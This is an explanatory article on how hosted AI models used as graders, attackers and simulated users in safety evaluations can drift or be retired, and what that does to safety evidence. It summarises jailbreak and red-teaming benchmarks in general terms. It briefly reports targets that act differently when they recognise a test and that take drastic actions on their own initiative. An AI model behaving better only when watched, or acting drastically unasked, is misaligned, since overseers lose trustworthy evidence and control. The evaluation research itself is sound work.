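# Version pinning, deprecation and vendor dependence in safety evaluations that use hosted AI models

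## How hosted models become part of safety evidence

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves acceptably, including when users mean harm. Many evaluators now use other AI models to run these tests. One model writes hostile messages to the system, and another reads the replies and decides which are harmful. These are often hosted models, which run on a vendor's servers and which the evaluator reaches over the internet. The vendor can update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model, and the evaluator has no copy to fall back on. Version pinning means requesting one fixed release of a model and fixing every setting under the evaluator's control. Deprecation is the vendor's announcement that it will withdraw a model. Both are routine maintenance in most software, but in a safety evaluation they affect whether a published result still means what it did on the day of the test.

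### What happens in an API call

An evaluator uses a hosted language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The evaluator's program sends a model name and some text, and the vendor's servers send text back. The simplest example in OpenAI's developer guide has two fields, a model name (gpt-6-astra) and an input that asks for a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn. The reply is a structured record that contains the story. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same request can return a different story the next time.

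The evaluator of a hosted model sees only the request and the reply. The vendor keeps the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, store and run the weights. The vendor of a hosted model also controls the serving stack, which is everything between the request and the weights: the router that sends requests to machines, the safety classifiers that may block a message, the sampling code that chooses the words of the reply, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and the hardware. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the weights behind each of its model identifiers stay fixed, but the router, classifiers and sampling code can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

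The model name in a request can refer to a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed release of a model's weights, with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a different snapshot. Until the end of November 2026, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias on Anthropic's API, and requests under that name went to the latest dated release, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed chat-latest, its name for the newest model in the paid versions of ChatGPT, to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. Anthropic describes claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot, although many users take it for an alias because the identifier has no date.

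Pinning begins with choosing a snapshot over an alias. OpenAI strongly recommends this for finished applications because even snapshots from the same model family can give different results. Pinning does not rule out drift, a change over time in the behaviour an evaluator sees under one identifier. An intermediary can also replace the model entirely. On 19 November 2026, Databricks, a data platform that offers other companies' models, began redirecting calls for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Code that requests the older model still runs but receives responses from the newer one.

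Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, who study how to detect changes in hosted models, point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that many people depend on a pinned name continuing to refer to the same model. Developers want their applications to keep working, and researchers want to repeat their experiments. Regulators may assess a system once and then assume that the API still serves the same model. The paper adds that outsiders do not monitor most of these APIs.

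Vendors eventually withdraw their hosted models. A deprecated model usually keeps working until its retirement date, after which requests to it fail. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". For example, on 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to the model through Anthropic's own API now return an error.

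### Why evaluators use models to test models

The target is the system whose safety is being evaluated. A few lines of code can mark its answers to multiple-choice questions, but most safety questions have no answer key. To judge whether a reply would help a fraudster or flatters a user's false belief, someone has to read several paragraphs of free text and interpret them.

A grader is a model or classifier that reads and scores the target's outputs; many sources call it a "judge". Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has built-in graders, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* recommends them for open-ended answers. Inspect fills a template with the original question, the target's answer, the criterion for a good answer and some instructions, then sends it to the grader as a single request. The instructions tell the grader to reason about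 the answer and finish with a line giving a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Inspect then finds the last such line in the grader's reply and records the letter. For a behaviour with no reference answer, such as flattery or refusal, the evaluator writes the criterion directly into the template.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), whose *LLJ Cards* offers guidelines for documenting model graders, attribute the popularity of model grading to its low cost, scalability, flexibility, and often good agreement with human judgement. But they warn that safety evaluators often reduce a complicated notion of harm to a yes or a no, and that many assume a grader validated on one task will work for another.

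UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* calls the grader a "measurement instrument." A percentage from a graded test covers only the answers that received a usable verdict, so the grader affects the denominator as well as the number marked correct. Suppose a run has four answers. The grader marks one correct and one incorrect, its verdict on the third is unreadable, and scoring the fourth fails with an error. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, or one out of two, because it leaves the other two answers out of the denominator.

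Besides the graders, which assess what the target has written, other models write the other side of the conversation. An attacker model sends the target adversarial messages, such as disguised requests, false credentials, or a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. People also do this work, which is called red teaming, but a skilled person can hold only so many conversations in a day. A simulated user is a model that plays the human in a test conversation, often someone with no bad intentions, such as a customer who wants a refund or a patient with a worrying symptom. Evaluators need simulated users for multi-turn conversations because a fixed script cannot react to the target's last reply.

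One test can use models from several vendors. An introductory example from UK AISI sets an OpenAI model as the target and a Google model as the grader in a single command. One model can also fill more than one role. In Promptfoo, a red-teaming tool, a single setting selects the model that both writes the attacks and grades the results. In Inspect, the target grades its own answers by default if the evaluator doesn't specify a grader.

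### From a grade to a safety case

The percentage of a model's replies that are harmful can inform a safety decision only when someone uses it in an argument. Increasingly, that argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and designers of tall buildings have since adopted it, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for managing severe risks.

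Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's arguments convince them otherwise. An objective is often a ceiling on risk. In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues set it at a one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people. No test measures that probability directly, so the developer has to support the objective through a hierarchy of smaller claims, with evaluation results near the bottom.

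*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one such hierarchy for a hypothetical developer. Red-teamers try to get an AI assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests despite its safeguards. The developer grades each response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the grades produce a curve relating the harmful requests fulfilled to the hours spent evading the safeguards. A quantitative model converts these curves into an estimate of how much harm the assistant would add, which supports the top-level claim that the expected harm stays below a threshold. If a hosted model does the grading, any error in the grades affects every later step.

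The hypothetical developer also keeps testing after release, and must act before the estimated risk passes T. A safety case of this kind needs the same measurement repeated for as long as the assistant is in use, and the later figures have to be comparable with the earlier ones.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI rest largely on what developers find, or fail to find, when they test a finished system. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test results are one part of the safety argument among many. This criticism of how developers write safety cases today seems fair. But as long as the practice persists, safety cases will depend more on graded test results in AI than they would in aviation, so the reliability of the grader will matter more.

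### An invented example: 400 conversations

In this invented example, a developer wants to release an assistant that it runs on its own machines. A hosted attacker model plays the user in 400 conversations with the assistant and tries to draw out something harmful in each one. A hosted grader model then reads the transcripts and returns a readable verdict on every one. It flags 40 as harmful, a rate of 10%. The safety case sets a ceiling of 12%, so the developer concludes that the assistant meets it.

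The 12% ceiling allows 48 flags in 400 conversations, so eight more flags would put the rate exactly at the ceiling and a ninth would take it over. Chance alone could make that difference, because a 95% confidence interval around the 10% runs from roughly 7% to 13% with 400 conversations. A strict reviewer would ask for a larger test. The example leaves this sampling uncertainty aside and compares the observed rate with the ceiling, because its purpose is to show how the 10% can change for reasons unrelated to sample size.

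Suppose the developer has stored all 400 transcripts and the grader's verdict on each. There are three ways to revisit the result, and they differ in which models must still be available.

A reviewer can re-analyse the stored scores without running a model. They can recount the flags, calculate the confidence interval, or check whether the 40 harmful conversations cluster around one topic. Anyone with the file and the same method will get the same answer, even years later, but they have to accept each verdict as recorded.

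Re-scoring means grading the stored transcripts again, with the same grader or another one, without rerunning the attacker or the assistant. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that does this for any stored run, which saves the time and expense of generating the conversations again. By default, the command keeps the old scores alongside the new ones. The grader still has to be reachable. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command contacts the model endpoint recorded in the original run unless the evaluator names a substitute. The same grader may also return different grades. A vendor's default settings usually leave some randomness in the output, and UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next. Inspect's standard templates also add a new random code to each grading request, so that a target cannot insert text into its answer that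 passes for part of the template. Because this makes each request slightly different, re-scoring may not reproduce the original grades exactly.

Re-running means generating 400 new conversations from the start, which requires the attacker, the assistant and the grader. The attacker and the assistant will word their messages differently, so the new rate will differ somewhat from 10% even if nobody has changed anything. Re-running is the most expensive of the three and depends most on vendors' decisions. It is also the only one that can give a figure for the next version of the assistant, since the stored transcripts contain none of that version's replies.

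The developer's 10% could shift even if the assistant stays the same, because the grader may change under the same name. The vendor may point an alias to a different model or alter the serving stack without the developer knowing, and the grader might become stricter or more lenient as a result. Chehbouni and colleagues note that many evaluators rely on proprietary graders that vendors may update or deprecate without notice. They also report that some published studies identify the grader only as "ChatGPT", with no version, so readers cannot tell which model did the grading.

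The other problem is that the vendor will eventually retire the grader. Anthropic itself lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of retiring its models. The developer will still have the 400 transcripts and 400 verdicts, and the assistant may remain in use for years. But when the developer needs to know whether the assistant's next version is safer than the last, the grader that produced the 10% figure will no longer be available.

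## Which hosted models a result depends on, and how each can shift it

The developer in the invented example relies on two hosted models, the attacker and the grader. Published evaluations often depend on more, some of which appear only in a default setting, in the software around the target, or in the paper that introduced the test questions. To find them all, an evaluator can trace every message, document and score in one finished conversation back to its source.

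### Listing the models

The easiest models to find are those the evaluator names when starting a run. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic for testing how models behave in long conversations, has three roles. An auditor model invents a scenario from a short instruction and plays the user, so it is both the attacker and the simulated user. The target responds, and a grader scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The example command in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, names claude-sonnet-4-6 as the auditor and claude-opus-4-6 as the grader.

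The results in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) depend on two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) and three graders (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each auditor ran all 181 scenarios once against each target, so half of the 362 transcripts per target came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired that model on 30 November, so nobody can generate that half again through the company's own API, although anyone who has the transcripts can still re-score them. The same release introduced a realism classifier, a model that reads each of the auditor's messages before the target does and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The classifier is off by default in the current version, so two audits with the same auditor and grader may still differ in whether a third model vetted the messages.

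A result can also depend on other models through default settings. By default, Inspect has the target grade its own answers. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a suite of cybersecurity tests, sets default models for three further roles. In a test of whether the target gives useful help with cyberattacks, one model analyses the target's response and a grader classifies that analysis as benign or malicious. In a phishing test, another model plays the victim. All three roles default to gpt-4o-mini, but Inspect Evals used gpt-4.1 for the results it published in April 2026, so anyone who runs the suite with its default settings will use a different grader. The published tables give dated identifiers for the targets, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, but list the supporting model only as gpt-4.1. Five of the suite's eight tests need no supporting model because ordinary code checks the answers.

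The target's environment can also call hosted models. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents on a benchmark of 97 banking tasks. In one experiment, they had to drop two tasks because their setup lacked the OpenAI-hosted helper model those tasks rely on. The agents also have to search 698 documents, and the search may use an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Lim and colleagues ran a small embedding model themselves. In the benchmark's original results, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off solved 8.25% of the tasks when the search used text-emb-3-large and 12.37% when it used Qwen3-emb-8B.

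A run's log usually doesn't record the models that wrote or filtered the test items, because they did that work before the run began. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures how faithfully simulated users follow their instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its 2,141 scoring criteria, GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed them, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had language models draft the software tools, the mock database and the policy that the agent must follow for *τ²-Bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and then refined the drafts by hand. Evaluators can reuse finished items after the model that wrote them is no longer available. That model still matters if they want to add items of the same difficulty, or if it is also the grader. Jain and Sandhu list using the same model as writer and grader as a limitation of their study.

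Moderation endpoints and translation services are two more dependencies, and they can be easy to miss in a few lines of connecting code. A moderation endpoint is a vendor's hosted classifier for content such as hate or violence, and an evaluator might use one to screen test prompts or score replies. A translation service may translate English prompts into other languages, or translate the replies back into English for a grader that works best in that language. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) did not need a translator for *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* because people wrote the French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts in those languages.

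For each model on the list, the evaluator should record its role, exact identifier and settings, and whether anyone needs it to re-score the outputs or only to re-run the conversations. It also helps to note which way a change in the model would shift the result.

| Role | Makes the target look safer if it... | Makes the target look more dangerous if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | misses more harmful replies | flags more harmless replies |
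| Attacker or auditor | refuses, or makes weaker attempts | makes stronger attempts |
| Simulated user | gives up early, or volunteers what the target should have asked for | keeps pressing after a refusal |
| Filter on the attacker's messages | lets through messages that give away the test | makes the test harder to recognise |
| Moderation endpoint that screens prompts | removes more of the dangerous prompts | lets more of them through |
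| Translator | softens a harmful request or reply | makes a harmless reply sound harmful |
| Writer of new test items | writes easier items | writes harder items |
| Embedding or helper model | stops the target from reaching a risky step | hides a rule that the target should follow |

These directions are tendencies, and the effect in the last row can run in opposite directions within a single study. Lim and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which an agent made a change, such as submitting a transaction, before verifying the customer's identity. When the agents had to search for the relevant documents instead of being given them, this share fell from 41.7% to 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but rose from 10.4% to 14.6% for Qwen3.5-Flash.

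### How grader error enters the rate

The effect of a grader's mistakes can be calculated exactly. Let p be the true share of harmful outputs. The grader catches a share s of these, which adds s·p to the observed rate. The remaining outputs, a share of 1 − p, are harmless. The grader correctly passes a share c of them and wrongly flags the rest, which adds (1 − c)(1 − p). Together:

observed rate = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

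In the invented example, suppose careful human review would find 24 of the 400 conversations harmful, so p is 6%. Of the old grader's 40 flags, 22 are then correct and 18 are mistakes. Now suppose the vendor replaces this grader with a newer model, and the developer re-scores the same transcripts.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught, out of 24 | 22 (s = 0.917) | 23 (s = 0.958) |
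| Harmless conversations flagged, out of 376 | 18 (c = 0.952) | 39 (c = 0.896) |
| Total flags | 40 | 62 |
| Observed rate | 10% | 15.5% |

The ceiling is 12%, so the assistant passes with the old grader and fails with the new one on the same transcripts. The new grader is slightly better at detecting harm. But harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost 16 to 1, so a modest fall in c adds 21 flags, while a similar rise in s adds only one. If the assistant had never produced a harmful reply, the observed rate with the new grader would still be about 10.4%. Safety tests often look for rare behaviour, and the rarer the harm, the more the observed rate reflects the grader's false alarms.

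Comparisons between versions of the assistant are much more reliable, provided that the same grader scores both. Suppose the next version halves the true harm, from 24 conversations to 12. With s and c unchanged, the measured rate would fall by 2.6 percentage points with either grader, from 10% to 7.4% with the old one and from 15.5% to 12.9% with the new one. A developer who scored the first version with the old grader and the second with the new one would see the rate rise from 10% to 12.9%, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant had become more dangerous.

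A single accuracy figure for the grader won't reveal this problem. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 graders on 2,458 human-labelled items from research reports and coding work, and ranked them by balanced accuracy, which averages the equivalents of s and c. The two graders in the invented example score almost the same on that measure, at 93.4% and 92.7%. Graders with the same balanced accuracy can differ much more than these two do. A grader with s = 0.99 and c = 0.80 and another with s = 0.80 and c = 0.99 both have a balanced accuracy of 89.5%, but with a true rate of 6% the first would report 25% and the second 6%.

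The best balanced accuracies that Peng and colleagues measured were 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on coding (GPT-5.4), so even strong graders could realistically make errors on the scale of the invented example. A larger model from the same vendor is not always better at every kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tool-use criteria (81.8% against 72.1%) but lower on planning criteria (82.7% against 87.8%). Most of these criteria concern the quality of the work, not its safety.

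### Comparisons of safety graders

An evaluator who knows s and c can calculate the true rate from the observed one, but both numbers depend on what is being graded as well as on the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four open-weight safety graders with 6,642 human labels, using replies from four target models under five kinds of attack. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies, many of the graders performed close to chance. Accuracy also varied with the target. With plain harmful requests, one grader correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. A difference between two targets' observed harm rates may therefore come partly from how well the grader handles each target's style.

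The "close to chance" result comes from human labels on only those replies that another automated grader had already flagged. This excludes the plain refusals that are easy to grade. It also excludes any harm that the first grader missed, so the labels provide little evidence about s across all replies. The four graders are also specialised classifiers, mostly built on older models than the ones Peng and colleagues tested. The result is still a serious warning about false alarms. The researchers corrected each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful came last after this correction. In the invented example, precision is 55% for the old grader and 37% for the new one.

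A grader's instructions can also shift a result. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave graders records of AI agents' actions along with a written safety policy, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. They also measured how often verdicts changed when the request stayed the same, and subtracted this background rate. Among four small graders (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash), equivalent rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. It had no effect beyond that rate on GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger model. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on which of the four small graders was used, and nearly all of these changes were from unsafe to safe.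 The graders therefore do respond to the policy, but the same edit can have twice the effect on one as on another.

Alloula and colleagues tested 13 graders and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The graders largely applied the idea of safety they had acquired in training, even when their instructions defined it differently. The two findings are probably compatible, because Weng and colleagues changed how much risk counts as a violation, while Alloula and colleagues also changed which kinds of content count, for example by declaring sexual content safe. In either case, an evaluator who copies the old grader's instructions to a new grader cannot assume that the new one will apply the same threshold.

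Alloula and colleagues also found that s can fall even when the grader stays the same. They wrote 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, close to the graders' training cutoff. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the graders' average F1 score by 0.06 (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct). If an evaluator keeps the same grader for years, more and more of the language it grades will be missing from its training data.

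Some differences between graders are only in formatting. Weng and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 300 items but could use only 245 of the verdicts, because their software could not read the rest. Until 21 April 2026, CyberSecEval 4's phishing test recorded a zero if the grader surrounded its scores with formatting marks or introduced them with a sentence. The test measures how persuasively the target can write phishing messages, so each unreadable verdict made the target look less dangerous. According to Inspect Evals, the same fault had visibly lowered scores on another test with graders such as gpt-4o-mini.

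### Models that change the conversation

Re-scoring existing conversations can show the effect of a new grader, but not of a new attacker or simulated user, because either would have produced different conversations.

The simplest failure is an attacker that refuses to play its part after an update. Suppose the attacker in the invented example refuses in 100 of the 400 conversations, chosen at random, and the grader flags none of these. The flags fall from 40 to 30 and the observed rate from 10% to 7.5%, although the assistant hasn't improved. Counting the refusals separately and leaving them out brings the rate back to 30 out of 300, or 10%. But real refusals are unlikely to be random. If the attacker mainly refuses the most dangerous requests, leaving those conversations out still makes the assistant look safer than it is. A vendor can also stop the evaluation altogether by blocking the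 account. Meridian Labs warns Petri users that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports frequent account suspensions for submitting harmful text.

Petri's realism classifier shows how much a minor supporting model can affect results. Anthropic wanted targets to say less often that they were being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. On Claude models, the classifier reduced such remarks by a median of 37.2%, and by 47.3% when combined with rewritten scenarios. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some targets had overlooked opportunities for misbehaviour that were now less obvious. The added realism may therefore have made those targets look safer on that measure, when one would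 expect it to make them look less safe.

Among studies that swap simulated users, Lim and colleagues have the clearest result on a safety measure. They first tested Qwen3.5-Flash with gpt-4o-mini playing the customer, and the agent made a change before verifying the customer's identity in 32.0% of tasks (about 31). With deepseek-v4-pro as the customer, the rate was 10.4% (about 10 tasks), too large a gap to attribute to chance. They attribute the higher rate to the weaker simulator not taking the agent through the identity check properly, so that more conversations reached a change with the check incomplete.

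The swap also removed the apparent benefit of a safeguard. With gpt-4o-mini as the customer, giving the agent a set of written procedures cut the rate from 32.0% to 11.3%. With deepseek-v4-pro, the rate was already low without the procedures (10.4%), and adding them did not reduce it (11.5%). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the swap instead raised the rate, from 34.7% when another copy of the same model played the customer to 41.7% with deepseek-v4-pro, and the procedures helped in both cases. Lim and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, in a single domain, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, nobody could have predicted the direction of both changes from the simulators' general ability.

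Swapping a model can also change one measure and barely affect another. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, tried different simulated users with three assistants and kept the grader fixed. Sycophancy failures hardly changed, but failures on a second measure, labelled CV, rose steeply with stronger simulators. The paper examined 28 scenarios that an assistant had passed with a DeepSeek simulator and failed with a stronger one, Astra. Astra escalated the conversation, while DeepSeek asked tidy analytical questions that the assistant handled well. The paper concludes that its published CV failure rates are probably too low.

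Jain and Sandhu made the largest of these swaps, though they measured task success and not safety. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent for 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the simulated user. Average success ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and on the retail tasks alone it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. If a test measures whether an agent checks a customer's identity, a simulated customer who opens with a name and phone number removes part of the test, and the final score may not show it.

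Success rates are therefore a poor way to choose a simulator. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulator. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all of its instructions in only 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a framework for building simulated users, reports the same weakness. With one simulator based on Qwen3-32B, the rate at which flawed conversations still counted as successes reached 64.7%.

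Simulated users also behave differently from real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative, offered more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. In a safety test, a user who seldom pushes back would put less pressure on the target, probably making it look safer than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, add that simulators can misrepresent how hard tasks are for real users and represent some demographic groups worse than others.

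Evaluators can reduce their dependence on the simulator by leaving it fewer decisions. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a mock phone, and ordinary code determines what happens when the customer switches a setting. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of these simulations, against 40% in the older retail tasks, where only written instructions guide the customer. Most safety conversations have no equivalent of the phone, so the choice of model matters more. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses claude-sonnet-5, which was chosen after five experts rated the realism of six candidate simulators without knowing which was which. The simulator has the same instructions and settings for every target, so differences between targets do not come from a change of simulator. Adding a target on the same terms requires access to claude-sonnet-5.

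## Choosing between a vendor's model and one the evaluator runs

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on vendors by choosing models they can keep. For each role in an evaluation, they have five options: a hosted model, an open-weight model on another company's servers, an open-weight model on their own machines, a small classifier trained for one task, or people.

### The five options compared

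| Option | How long it lasts | Accuracy | Cost and hardware | Who can repeat the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Until the vendor changes or retires it | Often high without any training | A fee per request | Anyone with an account, while the model is available |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | The weights last, but the host may stop offering them | The best match hosted graders on some tests | A fee per request | Anyone, through this host or another |
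| Open-weight model on the evaluator's machines | As long as the evaluator keeps the weights and working software | As above | One or more GPUs, the processors that run AI models | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Small trained classifier | As above | Good on material like its training data, sometimes poor elsewhere | Labelled data and training, then one GPU | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes the weights |
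| People | Their labels last, but the same people may not be available again | The usual reference, although experts disagree on some items | The highest cost per item | Anyone who can recruit and train similar people |

Human graders cost far more than model graders. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a benchmark of 313 harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 per reply. With the hosted model GPT-4o-mini as the grader, they could test a dozen jailbreaks on every request, which produces over 3,700 replies, for less than $1. At those rates, grading the 400 conversations in the invented example would cost about $735 by hand and around ten cents with a model. Both figures would be higher in practice,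 because whole conversations cost more to grade than single replies.

The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends mainly on the model's size. Weights usually take up two bytes per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 26 GB of memory and one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB. Renting another company's servers avoids buying this hardware, and the evaluator can move the same weights elsewhere if the host drops the model. However, the host controls the serving stack, and two hosts may serve the same weights differently.

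An open-weight model can grade more accurately than a hosted one. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies to jailbreaks and agreed with each other on 93.4% of them. The open-weight model DeepSeek-v3 agreed with one expert on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. GPT-4o, a hosted model, agreed with them on 92.5% and 88.5% respectively. But DeepSeek-v3 is too large for most evaluators' own machines, so many would use it through a host.

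### Why three benchmarks looked for alternatives to hosted graders

Three widely used benchmarks from 2024 faced this choice, and each handled it differently.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a standard test for comparing attacks and defences. They considered hosted graders "far from ideal" because vendors can change them without warning and may not offer them a year later. They therefore trained their own classifier from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They had GPT-4 grade thousands of replies, then added those the classifier graded differently to its training data. They repeated this 15 times. The finished classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4.

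That comparison favours the classifier. GPT-4's 88.4% came from using an earlier paper's instructions, while the classifier learned from GPT-4 running on instructions that the researchers had tuned on the same validation set. The result still shows that a model small enough for one large GPU could do the job.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six graders with the majority vote of three experts on 300 items. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the items and GPT-4 on 90.3%, a difference of about one item. The researchers chose Llama-3-70B because GPT-4 was expensive and subject to change. The benchmark's software takes an API key for the grader, so the open-weight model still runs on another company's servers. Even with open weights, Llama-3-70B often refused to grade until the researchers wrote new instructions, and the smaller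 Llama-3-8B often refused even after that.

Souly and colleagues offered both kinds of grader, after an informal survey found AI researchers evenly split between hosted graders and ones they could run themselves. Their hosted grader follows a rubric that gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the reply is. They used about 15,000 of its scores to train Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google that runs on a single GPU. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hosted grader's scores differed from people's by 0.077 on average, and the small grader's by 0.084. The small grader was slightly better at ranking the jailbreaks by effectiveness.

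HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's small grader were both trained on a hosted model's judgments. Evaluators no longer need that model to re-score old replies, but the frozen graders have probably inherited some of its mistakes. Extending the training data in the same way would still require the original model or a substitute.

### How these graders perform now

HarmBench's classifier is still in use. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) adopted it after a small comparison in which it agreed with human judgments slightly more often than a GPT-4 grader did. Because its weights have not changed, results from different years show how much its accuracy depends on the replies it grades.

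| Study | What the classifier graded | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues (2024) | Their own validation set | 93.2% |
| Chao and colleagues (2024) | 200 jailbreak replies and 100 harmless examples | 78.3% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) | Two small sets of labelled replies | 82.0% and 90.0% |
| Mu (2026) | 400 replies from older models, including refusals | 88.3% |
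| *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) | Replies to plain harmful requests that another grader had already flagged | 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% for Gemma-27B |

The low figure from Chao and colleagues comes largely from false alarms on the harmless examples, which resemble harmful ones on the surface. The last row covers only the hardest replies, and changing the threshold for a harmful verdict did not help much with these. For JailJudge, another of the four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, no threshold separated harmful from harmless replies well.

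The 88.3% comes from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which compared six grading methods on the same human labels. StrongREJECT's rubric reached 89.5% on the 400 replies and 93.0% on a second set of 330 that excluded refusals. JailbreakBench's method scored lower on the second set, at 85.5%, and people judged only 64.7% of the replies it flagged to be harmful. The best method, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each one. It reached 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second.

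Of the six grading methods, only HarmBench's classifier ran in its original form. Mu ran the other five on a newer open-weight model, a version of Qwen with its refusals removed, so the results for JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT apply to their grading instructions, not the graders they released. The replies came from models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so it is unclear how well any of the six methods would grade replies from a current model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used StrongREJECT's small trained grader to make the first selection of replies, and people judged that a substantial share of those it had flagged were harmless.

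### A recent local grader: aipsy-judge

*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes a local grader for conversations about mental health. Before building it, Keeman and Keeman had three hosted models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) grade 3,000 AI messages. The three largely agreed on whether a user was in crisis, but not on how well the AI had responded. Of the messages where crisis handling applied, Claude marked 30.8% as failures and Gemini 9.7%. In one conversation, a user was holding blades and the AI did not direct them to help, yet Gemini gave the reply full marks. Averaging the three models' grades would have kept part of that leniency.

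Six of the seven ordinary open-weight models tested either failed to produce readable scores or rated almost everything highly. The exception, Gemma-4-26B, was trained further for under five hours on one GPU. Its training scores were a blend of the three hosted graders' scores, weighted for each measure according to a psychologist's ratings. The finished grader takes up about 27 GB and runs on a Mac with 48 GB of memory, so sensitive transcripts stay on the evaluator's machine.

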